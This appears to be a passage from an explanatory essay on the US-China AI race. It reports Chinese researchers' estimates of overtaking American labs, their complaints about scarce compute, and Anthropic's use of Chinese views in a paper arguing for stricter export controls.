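At a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups said there was a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. One speaker called even that "highly optimistic", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which draws on reporting by the South China Morning Post. These were speakers' guesses at one event.

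Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese developers, who already used the vast majority of theirs to serve customers and had little left for risky research. Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening, because American companies hadn't released all of their best models.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese and pointed to China's rapid rise in electric cars. But he said China would first have to make better chips, get more businesses to use AI and take more risks in research.

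These researchers know their own shortages better than outsiders do. They also have reasons to emphasize those shortages, since their companies need more chips and patient investors. Their estimate covers only the chance of overtaking the Americans, and a follower that stays six months behind can still respond to many American advances in time.

Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by saying China was still sharpening its swords while its opponent had mounted a Gatling gun. It also says the people in China who call export controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may be trying to influence Washington. Anthropic chose these views for a paper that argues for stricter controls, so they may not represent Chinese opinion. But Alibaba's technical lead, speaking in Beijing, also complained about scarce compute.
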